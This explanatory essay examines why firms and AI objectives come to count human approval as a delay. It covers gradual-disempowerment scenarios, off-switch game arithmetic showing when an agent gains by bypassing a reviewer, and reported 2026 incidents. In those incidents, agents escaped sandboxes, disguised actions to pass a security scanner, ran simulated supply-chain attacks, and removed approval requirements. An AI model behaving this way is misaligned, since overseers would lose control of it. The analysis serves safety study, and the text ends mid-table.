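If the board of the fictional electricity operator banned AI from its control room, its engineers would still plan the next day's supply using a weather forecast, which could come from an AI model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025.

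The operator would also be connected to other people's AI. RAND researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI adjusting the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A grid that relied on those reserves would depend on building software that its engineers had never seen. In thousands of other simulations, RAND gave AI to a growing number of grid operators, and the performance of the whole grid began to decline. The operators without AI struggled to interpret their neighbours' unexpected actions. These results come from models, and a real grid's coordination rules might prevent the problem. Still, the results suggest that one company's ban would not protect it from the effects of AI used by others.

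AI can also influence infrastructure through software suppliers. Programmers at the company that makes an operator's switching software may use AI to write some of it. An engineer approves each update, usually without knowing which lines a model wrote. Once installed, the AI-written code runs without any AI and can act within milliseconds. The model that wrote it may have had only the authority to propose a change to a programmer. The scale of authority grades what a system may do while it is running, so it doesn't measure this kind of influence.

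Ewbank reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that writes and improves programs, found a better rule for assigning work to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A hospital that rents Google's servers probably benefits from it without having chosen to use AI.

A fault in shared software can reach many organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The cause was an ordinary software defect, but a defect written by an AI model could spread in the same way.

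Different suppliers may also rely on the same AI model. An operator might buy demand forecasts from one company and maintenance advice from another, partly so that a single mistake couldn't affect both, and then discover that both products depend on the same model. If the cloud provider hosting that model withdrew it overnight, both products could stop working. Code the model had already written would keep running, although the supplier might find it harder to maintain.

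Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, expects a correction in the AI market at some point and asks what plants would do if an AI product disappeared with it (*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, 2026). Plants already have this problem with older suppliers. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, 58% of industrial practitioners said their operations would be down within a year if their main automation supplier vanished. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 10% could continue indefinitely.

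### How deeply AI is embedded in industrial control

Survey results differ widely, mostly because the surveys measure different things. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026) reports a Cisco survey in which 61% of industrial organisations were deploying AI at scale. Cisco sells the networks that such deployments need, and its figure could include cameras that check products for defects. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, only 19% of respondents used AI in four or more areas of their operations.

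A separate SANS survey comes closest to measuring AI's authority, because it asked whether AI could send anything to the machinery. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. If these percentages describe the same organisations, at most about one in ten has AI that it knows can send commands. The share whose AI can act alone may be lower still, because a person may have to approve each command.

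Another 26% of those deployments belonged to organisations that did not know whether the AI could write to their control systems. This can happen because a typical arrangement joins an AI platform, a cloud host and a supplier's control equipment, and nobody documents what the combination can do. Each company can describe its own part correctly while the plant's owner does not know that the AI has a path to the valves.

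Agents are even rarer, at least in industrial security. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) summarises a survey, sponsored by security companies, that found agents in production at 5.0% of organisations and in pilots or trials at another 16.2%. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. The sponsors had reason to report enthusiasm for the technology, so the low production figure is fairly credible.

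Analysts report both limits on AI's authority and moves to expand it. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that utilities are quickly adopting AI for forecasting and planning, but that security, regulation and operational risk limit its use for autonomous control in real time. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, adds another obstacle, quoting an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Lee, however, says early adopters are moving AI into the control loop and that some companies are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. S&P Global reports that energy companies have invested in autonomous agents faster than other industries, but investment is a poor measure of authority because a company can invest heavily in agents that only draft reports.

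Regulators may not know much more about how utilities use AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked the state's utility regulator in October 2026 to review utilities' use of AI, saying its extent was not public. A month earlier, New York had ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) describes growing use in inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which involves operating switches.

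On this evidence, AI is already well established in forecasting and maintenance, but general-purpose agents rarely appear to control industrial machinery directly. Nobody seems to have measured how much infrastructure depends on AI indirectly, through suppliers and cloud services, and that dependence could be much larger.

Although AI adoption has been slow, few practitioners were confident that people could run their plant by hand for long. Of the 696 practitioners in the SANS survey on resilience, only 15% said their plant could keep its critical processes running safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control software. Another 34% thought they could partly manage it, and 40% did not know. In many plants, an AI system given authority over the machinery would take over from older software, and the people who once did the work by hand may already have retired.

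## Why organisations come to count human decision time as a cost

Suppose the fictional electricity operator has software that studies each plan for rerouting current, and an engineer spends ten minutes checking each result. When the software needs an hour per plan, nobody minds the ten minutes much. When a newer version needs 36 seconds, her check accounts for nearly all of the wait, although she works as fast as before.

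### The arithmetic of one approval

If the machine's work takes m minutes and the approval takes h minutes, the human share of the cycle is h / (m + h). Removing the approval makes the cycle (m + h) / m times faster. The table below assumes one engineer, ten-minute approvals, and studies that each start once she has approved the previous one.

| Machine work | Whole cycle | Human share | Speed-up without approval | Plans in eight hours, with and without approval |
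|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 14% | 1.2 times | 7 and 8 |
| 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 63% | 2.7 times | 30 and 80 |
| 0.6 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 94% | 18 times | 45 and 800 |

Removing the approval saves ten minutes per plan in every row, but keeping it means giving up about one plan a day with the slow software and about 755 with the fast software. That loss is real only if somebody wants 800 plans a day. If the network needs twenty, the company loses almost nothing by keeping the approval, and a manager who quotes the eighteen-fold speed-up is describing capacity the company has no use for.

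Some work also doesn't have to run in sequence. If the software can start on the next plan while the engineer reads the last one, the company can hire more engineers. It would need 17 to check 800 plans in eight hours, and each plan would still take 10.6 minutes from start to finish. The main cost of review would then be salaries instead of lost output.

As long as the approval stays, faster software can shorten the process only so much. If the software took no time at all, the original 70-minute cycle would fall only to ten minutes, a sevenfold gain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about programs in 1967. A company that buys software a hundred times faster will find its process only 6.6 times faster, and the engineer's ten-minute approval is the obvious place to look for further gains.

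### Two companies deciding whether to keep review

Competition can make a company give up a review that it would prefer to keep. Suppose two companies process payments for shops, and each earns $10 million a year while both have people review unusual transactions. A company that is faster than its rival takes $4 million of profit from it. A company that drops review loses $2 million more through mistakes than it saves on reviewers. In millions of dollars, the profits are:

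| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A drops review | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

A earns $2 million more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn $8 million each, although each would have earned $10 million if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company's managers are reckless or prefer machines.

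Dropping review is profitable only while speed brings in more than mistakes cost, here $4 million against $2 million. If courts made the companies compensate shops for wrongly blocked payments, mistakes might cost $5 million, and each company would then earn more by keeping its reviewers, whatever the other did. In a chemical plant, mistakes may cost that much even without court-ordered compensation. A regulator can require both companies to keep review, which removes the temptation to drop it. If customers will pay for care, speed brings in less than $4 million and might even lose money. Two companies that expect to compete for decades may also keep review because each knows the other would retaliate if it didn't, though this is harder to sustain among fifty companies.

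If mistakes cost less than the reviewers do, both companies do better without review. But this comparison includes only what each company itself pays. If shops bear most of the damage, review can look like a waste of money to a company and still be worth having for everybody else.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see this as an old problem with a known remedy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists American industries that raced to the bottom on safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. These races happened because companies could pass the costs of poor safety to others, and they ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs. Their recent example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its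 licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They compare only these three companies and Tesla, but the comparison fits their explanation, since a licence that officials can revoke makes mistakes very expensive.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same competitive pressure to whole societies. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Their argument has six steps:

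1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
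5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread. A rich automated industry can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If the losses accumulate, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends heavily on its second step. A government that needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order, and one that needs taxpayers has to keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well, because it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. Its democracy was well established before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one form of dependence on citizens. But Norway has always needed its citizens' work,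 so it doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer depended on its citizens at all.

One mechanism in the paper is that companies stop training people for jobs they expect to automate. If the electricity operator thinks agents will handle switching in five years, it has little reason to hire trainee engineers now. Five years later it may have nobody who can check the agents properly, and then the ten-minute approval really will be a delay with no benefit.

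Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and adds a seventh step, which is that people will set AI systems up to act on their own because that is more efficient, and those who refuse will lose to those who don't. He is answering the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he reads as assuming that AI systems will have human owners, who will therefore control them. Ownership certainly doesn't guarantee control, because an owner who loses money every time she intervenes may own a system for years without directing anything it does.

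Mowshowitz also doubts that laws requiring human oversight would help much. He imagines reviewers who cannot understand the decisions they review, know they are the bottleneck, and expect to be replaced if they argue. Enforcement would be difficult too, because jurisdictions compete and an AI system could get a person to sign on its behalf.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the feedback in such scenarios always makes matters worse, with no strikes, political movements or backlash to slow things down. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that pressure in one system spreads to the others, so that a state trying to protect workers, for example, faces lobbying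 from the companies replacing them. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show how much resistance there would be or how often it would win. The argument therefore supports a claim about the direction of the pressure much better than it supports a forecast. Jedlička also thinks conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could itself be among the most disruptive events.

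### Critch's production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates this competition with three versions of one story. In the first, software takes over management, and companies that automate their decisions negotiate faster than the rest. They come to trade mostly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until this "production web" can run without outside input. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, while stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All three versions end with companies using up resources that people need to survive.

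Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, a single careful company may change very little, because competitors can take its customers while it decides. He therefore proposes reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving AI systems better goals.

The version with automated banks shows a weakness in the regulatory remedy. A country that requires review makes it safe for two companies there to keep their reviewers, but the country may then face the same choice in competing with its neighbours, depending on the industry. A manufacturer can move abroad fairly easily, whereas an electricity network has to stay where its customers are.

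The later parts of the story are harder to defend. A fully automated company could still serve its shareholders, and it is not obvious why it would destroy drinking water they need. In the story, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, so even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. This is a separate assumption about AI that does not follow from competition over speed. A slow process would also give people years to respond. In Critch's version where banks adapt, some people try, but their governments find that they could close the web only through civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them. Ordinary competition is nearly enough to explain the early part, in which companies stop waiting for people, but the ending also requires misdirected systems, deep dependence and a long failure to act.

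### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, because institutions are slow to adopt technology where mistakes are costly. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Institutions have good reason to be cautious. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

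In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. Wide use of unsupervised AI in high-stakes jobs would therefore be evidence against their view, but a new model with excellent test scores is not. Supporters of the disempowerment argument expect much faster effects, and Mowshowitz reports one estimate of five to ten years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems fair, because both sides allow for a slow start.

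Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that superhuman speed is rarely necessary. Where it is, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. This is a good answer to the claim that people will have to give up control because physical processes move too fast for them. It applies less well to the payment companies, whose customers could safely wait ten minutes but don't want to.

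Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every action, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues agree, but the two groups differ over what replaces approval. Narayanan and Kapoor count audits, monitoring and automatic limits as human control, and they expect businesses to want such control because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that oversight boards will remain in place but lose any real ability to understand or redirect what they oversee.

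### What companies and governments say about waiting

Opinion in the computer security industry seems to have moved against having a human approve every action. IT Brew's *Why your agentic AI still needs a human in the loop* (August 2025) quoted an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks who called a human in the loop the current standard. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a security conference that a human in the loop was "just too slow" for much of the defence against attacks by AI agents. He claimed that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds, in which case a ten-minute approval would come too late.

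Other specialists worry more about volume. A reviewer can closely read ten outputs a day but will approve whatever arrives when there are 100,000, according to Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will soon deploy agents by the thousands. *The Authority Gap*, from ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, recommends that people audit the rules and guardrails instead of individual transactions.

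TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* cites a survey in which 57% of IT leaders predicted that they would take people out of the loop within a year. This is the most striking number here but also one of the least reliable, because the article doesn't name the survey and was written by an executive at Extreme Networks, a company that sells network equipment. The article does give a good account of how review could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. In its example, an agent repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. In the morning a person reads the log, which doesn't flag three other changes the agent made along the way, and assumes all is well. A series of reasonable delegations has had much the same effect as handing over control of the network.

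Governments face some of this pressure too. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has announced that agents will run half of its public sector. "Run" could mean anything from drafting letters to deciding who receives a benefit, so the announcement is better evidence that the government wants to use agents widely than that it has given them authority. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this ambition, because AI, unlike officials, can apply policies around the clock.

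Many of the same specialists still want people to approve the most dangerous actions. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at an August 2026 conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, describes in *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* an emerging model in which an agent must stop for a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, deploys code or opens sensitive data. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* makes a similar case. Its author works for Yubico, which sells security keys, so there is a commercial interest on this side too.

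Together, these statements suggest that businesses are giving up human approval of routine actions faster than of dangerous ones. This may be sensible if someone can stop a system that goes wrong. But in the ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour.

### Military doctrine

Armed forces valued fast decisions long before they had AI. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and the faster side leaves its enemy responding to a situation that has already changed. The US Marine Corps' manual *Warfighting* (1997) teaches that whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains a great and often decisive advantage. The US Defense Department subtitled its 2023 AI adoption strategy "Accelerating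 Decision Advantage".

The competitive argument is stronger for armies than for most businesses. A payment company that loses business to a careless rival can ask a regulator to restrain them both, but an army has no comparable authority to ask, and a treaty on decision speed would be very hard to verify. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

Even so, American policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require a person to approve every shot, and reports about military targeting suggest that approval can be very quick. Delay also has military value when the information is wrong, because acting on it quickly could be disastrous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

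### How far businesses have gone

Adoption has been more modest than the conference speeches suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is two years old, and use has grown since. But agents with real authority are still uncommon in industry. The Nozomi Networks survey found them in production at 5% of organisations, far below the figure of 57% of IT leaders removing people within a year.

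The law also requires some sectors to keep people involved. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor, and American airlines must fly with at least two pilots. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices that use AI. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

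These rules show that a society can protect human decision time for decades when it wants to. They may be a less useful guide to new uses of AI. Reactors and airliners are few and easy for inspectors to find, and their accidents are public. An agent that reschedules repairs for a water company could cause damage that is much less visible.

### When waiting does harm

Some of the delay that companies complain about is waste. The plan might sit unopened on the engineer's screen for eight of her ten minutes, which makes nobody safer. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not generally favour haste, complain that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

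In other cases delay kills people. When someone's heart stops in a way that an electric shock could correct, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute before the shock. Automated defibrillators in stations and offices therefore read the heart's rhythm and decide whether a shock is needed, so a bystander does not have to wait for a doctor's approval. A defibrillator can have this authority for three reasons that don't apply to a general agent in a control room: it makes one narrow decision, manufacturers can test it on thousands of recorded rhythms, and it is designed to withhold the shock if the rhythm doesn't call for one.

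Companies may find it difficult to tell which kind of delay they have. They can see exactly how long review takes, because every case has a time stamp, but they rarely see the accidents that review prevents. Suppose the electricity operator's engineers catch one disastrous plan in every 10,000, and each of those plans would have cost $5 million. An approval is then worth $500 on average and takes about $10 of an engineer's time. If managers tried 2,000 plans without approval, there would be an 82% chance that nothing went wrong, and they would probably call the trial a success.

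## When an AI system's own objective penalises waiting for people

Even if the electricity operator's managers keep the engineers' approval because they decide it is worth the delay, their agents may still work against it, because an objective can penalise delay without mentioning people. For example, an agent might earn 10 points for rerouting current around a fault and take one step a second, where a step is one round of looking at the situation and choosing what to do. If an engineer needs five minutes to answer its question, the agent waits 300 steps. How much that wait lowers the agent's score depends on how the designers wrote the objective.

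| Objective | Effect of the five-minute wait |
|---|---|
| Finish before a deadline | None if there is time to spare, otherwise the loss of all 10 points |
| Pay 0.01 points per step | The agent loses 3 points |
| Count a reward for 1% less with each step of delay | The 10 points shrink to about 0.5 |
| Earn points only for finished tasks | None, unless the attempt ends before the engineer answers |

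Designers have ordinary reasons to penalise delay. A hospital's generator may run out of fuel at a certain hour, so the deadline is real. A penalty for each step saves computing and stops an agent from repeating the same actions without progress. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, keeps the total reward finite when a task has no end.

The last row matters most during training. In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. Often a program does the scoring and nobody is available to answer questions. Suppose an instruction is ambiguous, and an agent that guesses its meaning finishes correctly seven times in ten. An agent that stops to ask never finishes, so it scores zero. Training would favour guessing, even though the users would have preferred to be asked. Adding a simulated user who answers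 would fix this, provided the score doesn't also penalise the extra steps. Developers often train language models without discounting later rewards within a task, so rewards for finished tasks are probably a likelier source of haste in current agents than discounting is.

### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason to ask despite the delay. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it does, using a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind whose value to her is U, which may be positive or negative, and it has three choices:

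1. It can bypass her and act at once, which is worth U.
2. It can propose the action and wait. If she allows it, the result is worth U, and if she switches the robot off, the result is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A perfectly rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Writing E for the average over everything the robot considers possible, the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is:

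Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good. If the robot is certain which it is, Δ is zero and the robot has nothing to gain by asking.

The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information about U. If it treated the off switch as a random hazard, like lightning, it would have no reason to leave the switch working. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, expressed this older worry about machines with fixed goals as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

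In the original game, asking carries no penalty and takes no time. Two later models add a penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) penalises the human side for the mental effort of being asked, whether the person then trusts the AI or steps in. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) has separate penalties for asking and for overseeing, and gives each side information that the other lacks. A designer might well include such penalties to spare people needless questions. The arithmetic below combines them into a single penalty, c, which could equally come from a deadline or a penalty per step.

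### How much a question is worth

Suppose a switching action has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.1 probability of overloading a neighbouring line, which is worth −50. The agent can't tell which case it is in, but the engineer can.

Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

Asking first: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − c = 9 − c

Asking is better for the agent only if c is below 5, the average loss the engineer prevents (a one-in-ten chance of losing 50).

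Suppose the agent wrongly believes that an overload would mean a loss of only 5. It values acting at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 and asking at 9 − c, where c is the penalty for asking, so it asks only if c is below 0.5. If c is 1, the agent acts even though it has no goal of avoiding the engineer. It expects 8.5 but gets 4 on average, when asking would have brought 8. It would make the same mistake if it knew the true loss but put the chance of an overload at 1% instead of 10%.

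Discounting can have the same effect without any error. Suppose there is no penalty for asking, but each step of waiting reduces the value of the result by 1%, a discount factor of 0.99. After n steps, asking is worth 9 × 0.99ⁿ. The agent with correct beliefs waits only while this is above 4, which is at most 80 steps, whereas the overconfident agent waits at most five.

How long eighty steps last depends on the agent's speed. At one step a minute, the engineer would have 80 minutes, which is plenty for a five-minute check. At one step a second she would have 80 seconds, and at ten steps a second she would have eight. A company that moved its agents to faster chips could therefore make them stop asking, even if their objective stayed the same and its engineers worked no more slowly. At one step a second, the discount factor would have to be at least about 0.9973 for the agent to wait the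 full five minutes. Designers could avoid the problem by discounting by clock time instead of by step, or by not counting steps while a question is pending.

Running for years does not by itself give an agent a reason to hurry. With no deadline, discounting or other penalty for delay, it would wait a week for the engineer's answer, since the answer is still worth 5 when it comes. But if it earns points for each finished task and can work on only one at a time, it finishes fewer tasks when it waits. Some delays also do harm whatever the objective, for instance if a line is overheating while the question sits in a queue.

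Patience also differs from a willingness to be stopped. An agent that is certain of its goal and gives full weight to the distant future loses more by being switched off than one that considers only the next hour. It might wait for approval of a repair and still have a reason to avoid a shutdown. Conversely, an agent that acts without asking may stop at once when told to.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

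The engineer in this example always knows the right answer. Suppose instead that she stops a bad action with probability d and wrongly stops a good one with probability f. Asking then beats acting only if:

c < 5d − 9f

If she judges every action correctly, the limit is 5, as before. If she catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly stops 10% of good ones, the limit falls to 3.1. If she approves everything without reading it, the limit is zero. Like an impatient manager, the agent then has no reason to wait for her answer, and its objective favours bypassing her.

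Overconfidence makes this much worse. For the agent that puts the loss at 5, the limit is 0.5d − 9f. If the engineer wrongly refuses one in every 18 good actions, the limit falls to zero, even if they catch every bad one. Above that rate, the agent would rather act without asking, even if asking carried no penalty and the answer came instantly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot that is certain of what a person wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. Their example of when deferring would be wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since nobody would want the child to have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain and knows that the person is irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025),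 which also allows for imperfect human reasoning, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave its off switch working, so an uncertain robot may still bypass a person who errs too often.

The car is right about the toddler, but an agent that wrongly thought of an experienced engineer as a toddler would reason the same way, and its overconfidence would make that mistake more likely to matter.

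Even a rational reviewer may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code will work on. If the assistant asks every time, she can't tell the good proposals from the bad. If it asks only about code for version 1.0, she learns from the question which code it has and can answer correctly. But the assistant must then handle code for version 2.0 without consulting her, which can be best for both of them. An assistant that could describe the code in its question would avoid this problem, though she would have more to read.

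Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making agents less sure of themselves works only up to a point. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants waits more readily but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Companies that compete on finished work would quickly notice the loss.

The game is also limited because it covers a single decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of further information. "The Off-Switch Game" notes that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Current agents built on language models also don't generally calculate U or apply a discount factor. They mostly follow habits acquired in training, so the arithmetic shows whether an objective favours waiting for a person but doesn't predict how often an agent will act without waiting.

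### Agents that exceeded their authority

In several cases in 2026, AI agents went beyond what people had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work by itself for very long periods. When this model met a restriction in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

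In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. It followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to do so. In another case, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security scanner that had blocked it, and explained this in its comments to the user.

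OpenAI paused access to the model, retrained it, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The account gives examples but no rate, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was. It also suggests that the model may have broken restrictions because it had forgotten them, not because it was impatient. OpenAI found its models worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. The hour spent on the sandbox, in particular, fits a strong push to finish the task much better than it fits impatience, because asking a colleague which instruction applied would probably have been quicker.

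GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain also said that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* interprets this as a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority.

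That is what one would expect if training that discouraged giving up also discouraged stopping to ask, since both leave the task unfinished. But Jain did not say that one had caused the other. All three articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report, and none gives the number of tests or the failure rate. (OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports.)

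The best numbers come from simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI gave the model difficult security exercises in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's response, so the agent could not reach a real system. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

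Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives a higher rate from AISI's published results. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It is unclear why the 29.2% differs from the 12%. According to both accounts, the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. The drop to 2 in 500 suggests that much of the behaviour depended on how the model interpreted an ambiguous limit.

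Incidents outside simulations are harder to interpret. Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models went beyond their scope in security evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In one incident during an AISI exercise covering seven models and 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributed such behaviour to an agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective.

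OpenAI also looked for this kind of behaviour in ordinary office work. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, simulating the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by Sol in 73, both well under 1%. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement to approve each action, so the helper would no longer have had to wait for approval.

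OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading instructions too permissively. Overeagerness is the closest any of these accounts comes to impatience, but a model may be eager to finish without being sensitive to delay. To show impatience, researchers would have to give an agent the same task repeatedly, vary only how long a person takes to answer, and see whether it oversteps more often when answers are slow. None of these tests did that. They show agents exceeding their authority, and most cases fit an objective that rewards finished work, but they don't show that waiting was the reason.

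### Training a model to stop and ask

There is also evidence that training can make agents more likely to stop. OpenAI trained Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when an agent must pause for the user's approval, for example before some purchases and messages. It then tested several models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The figures below are the shares of tests with a harmful or unauthorised result.

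| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any such result, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
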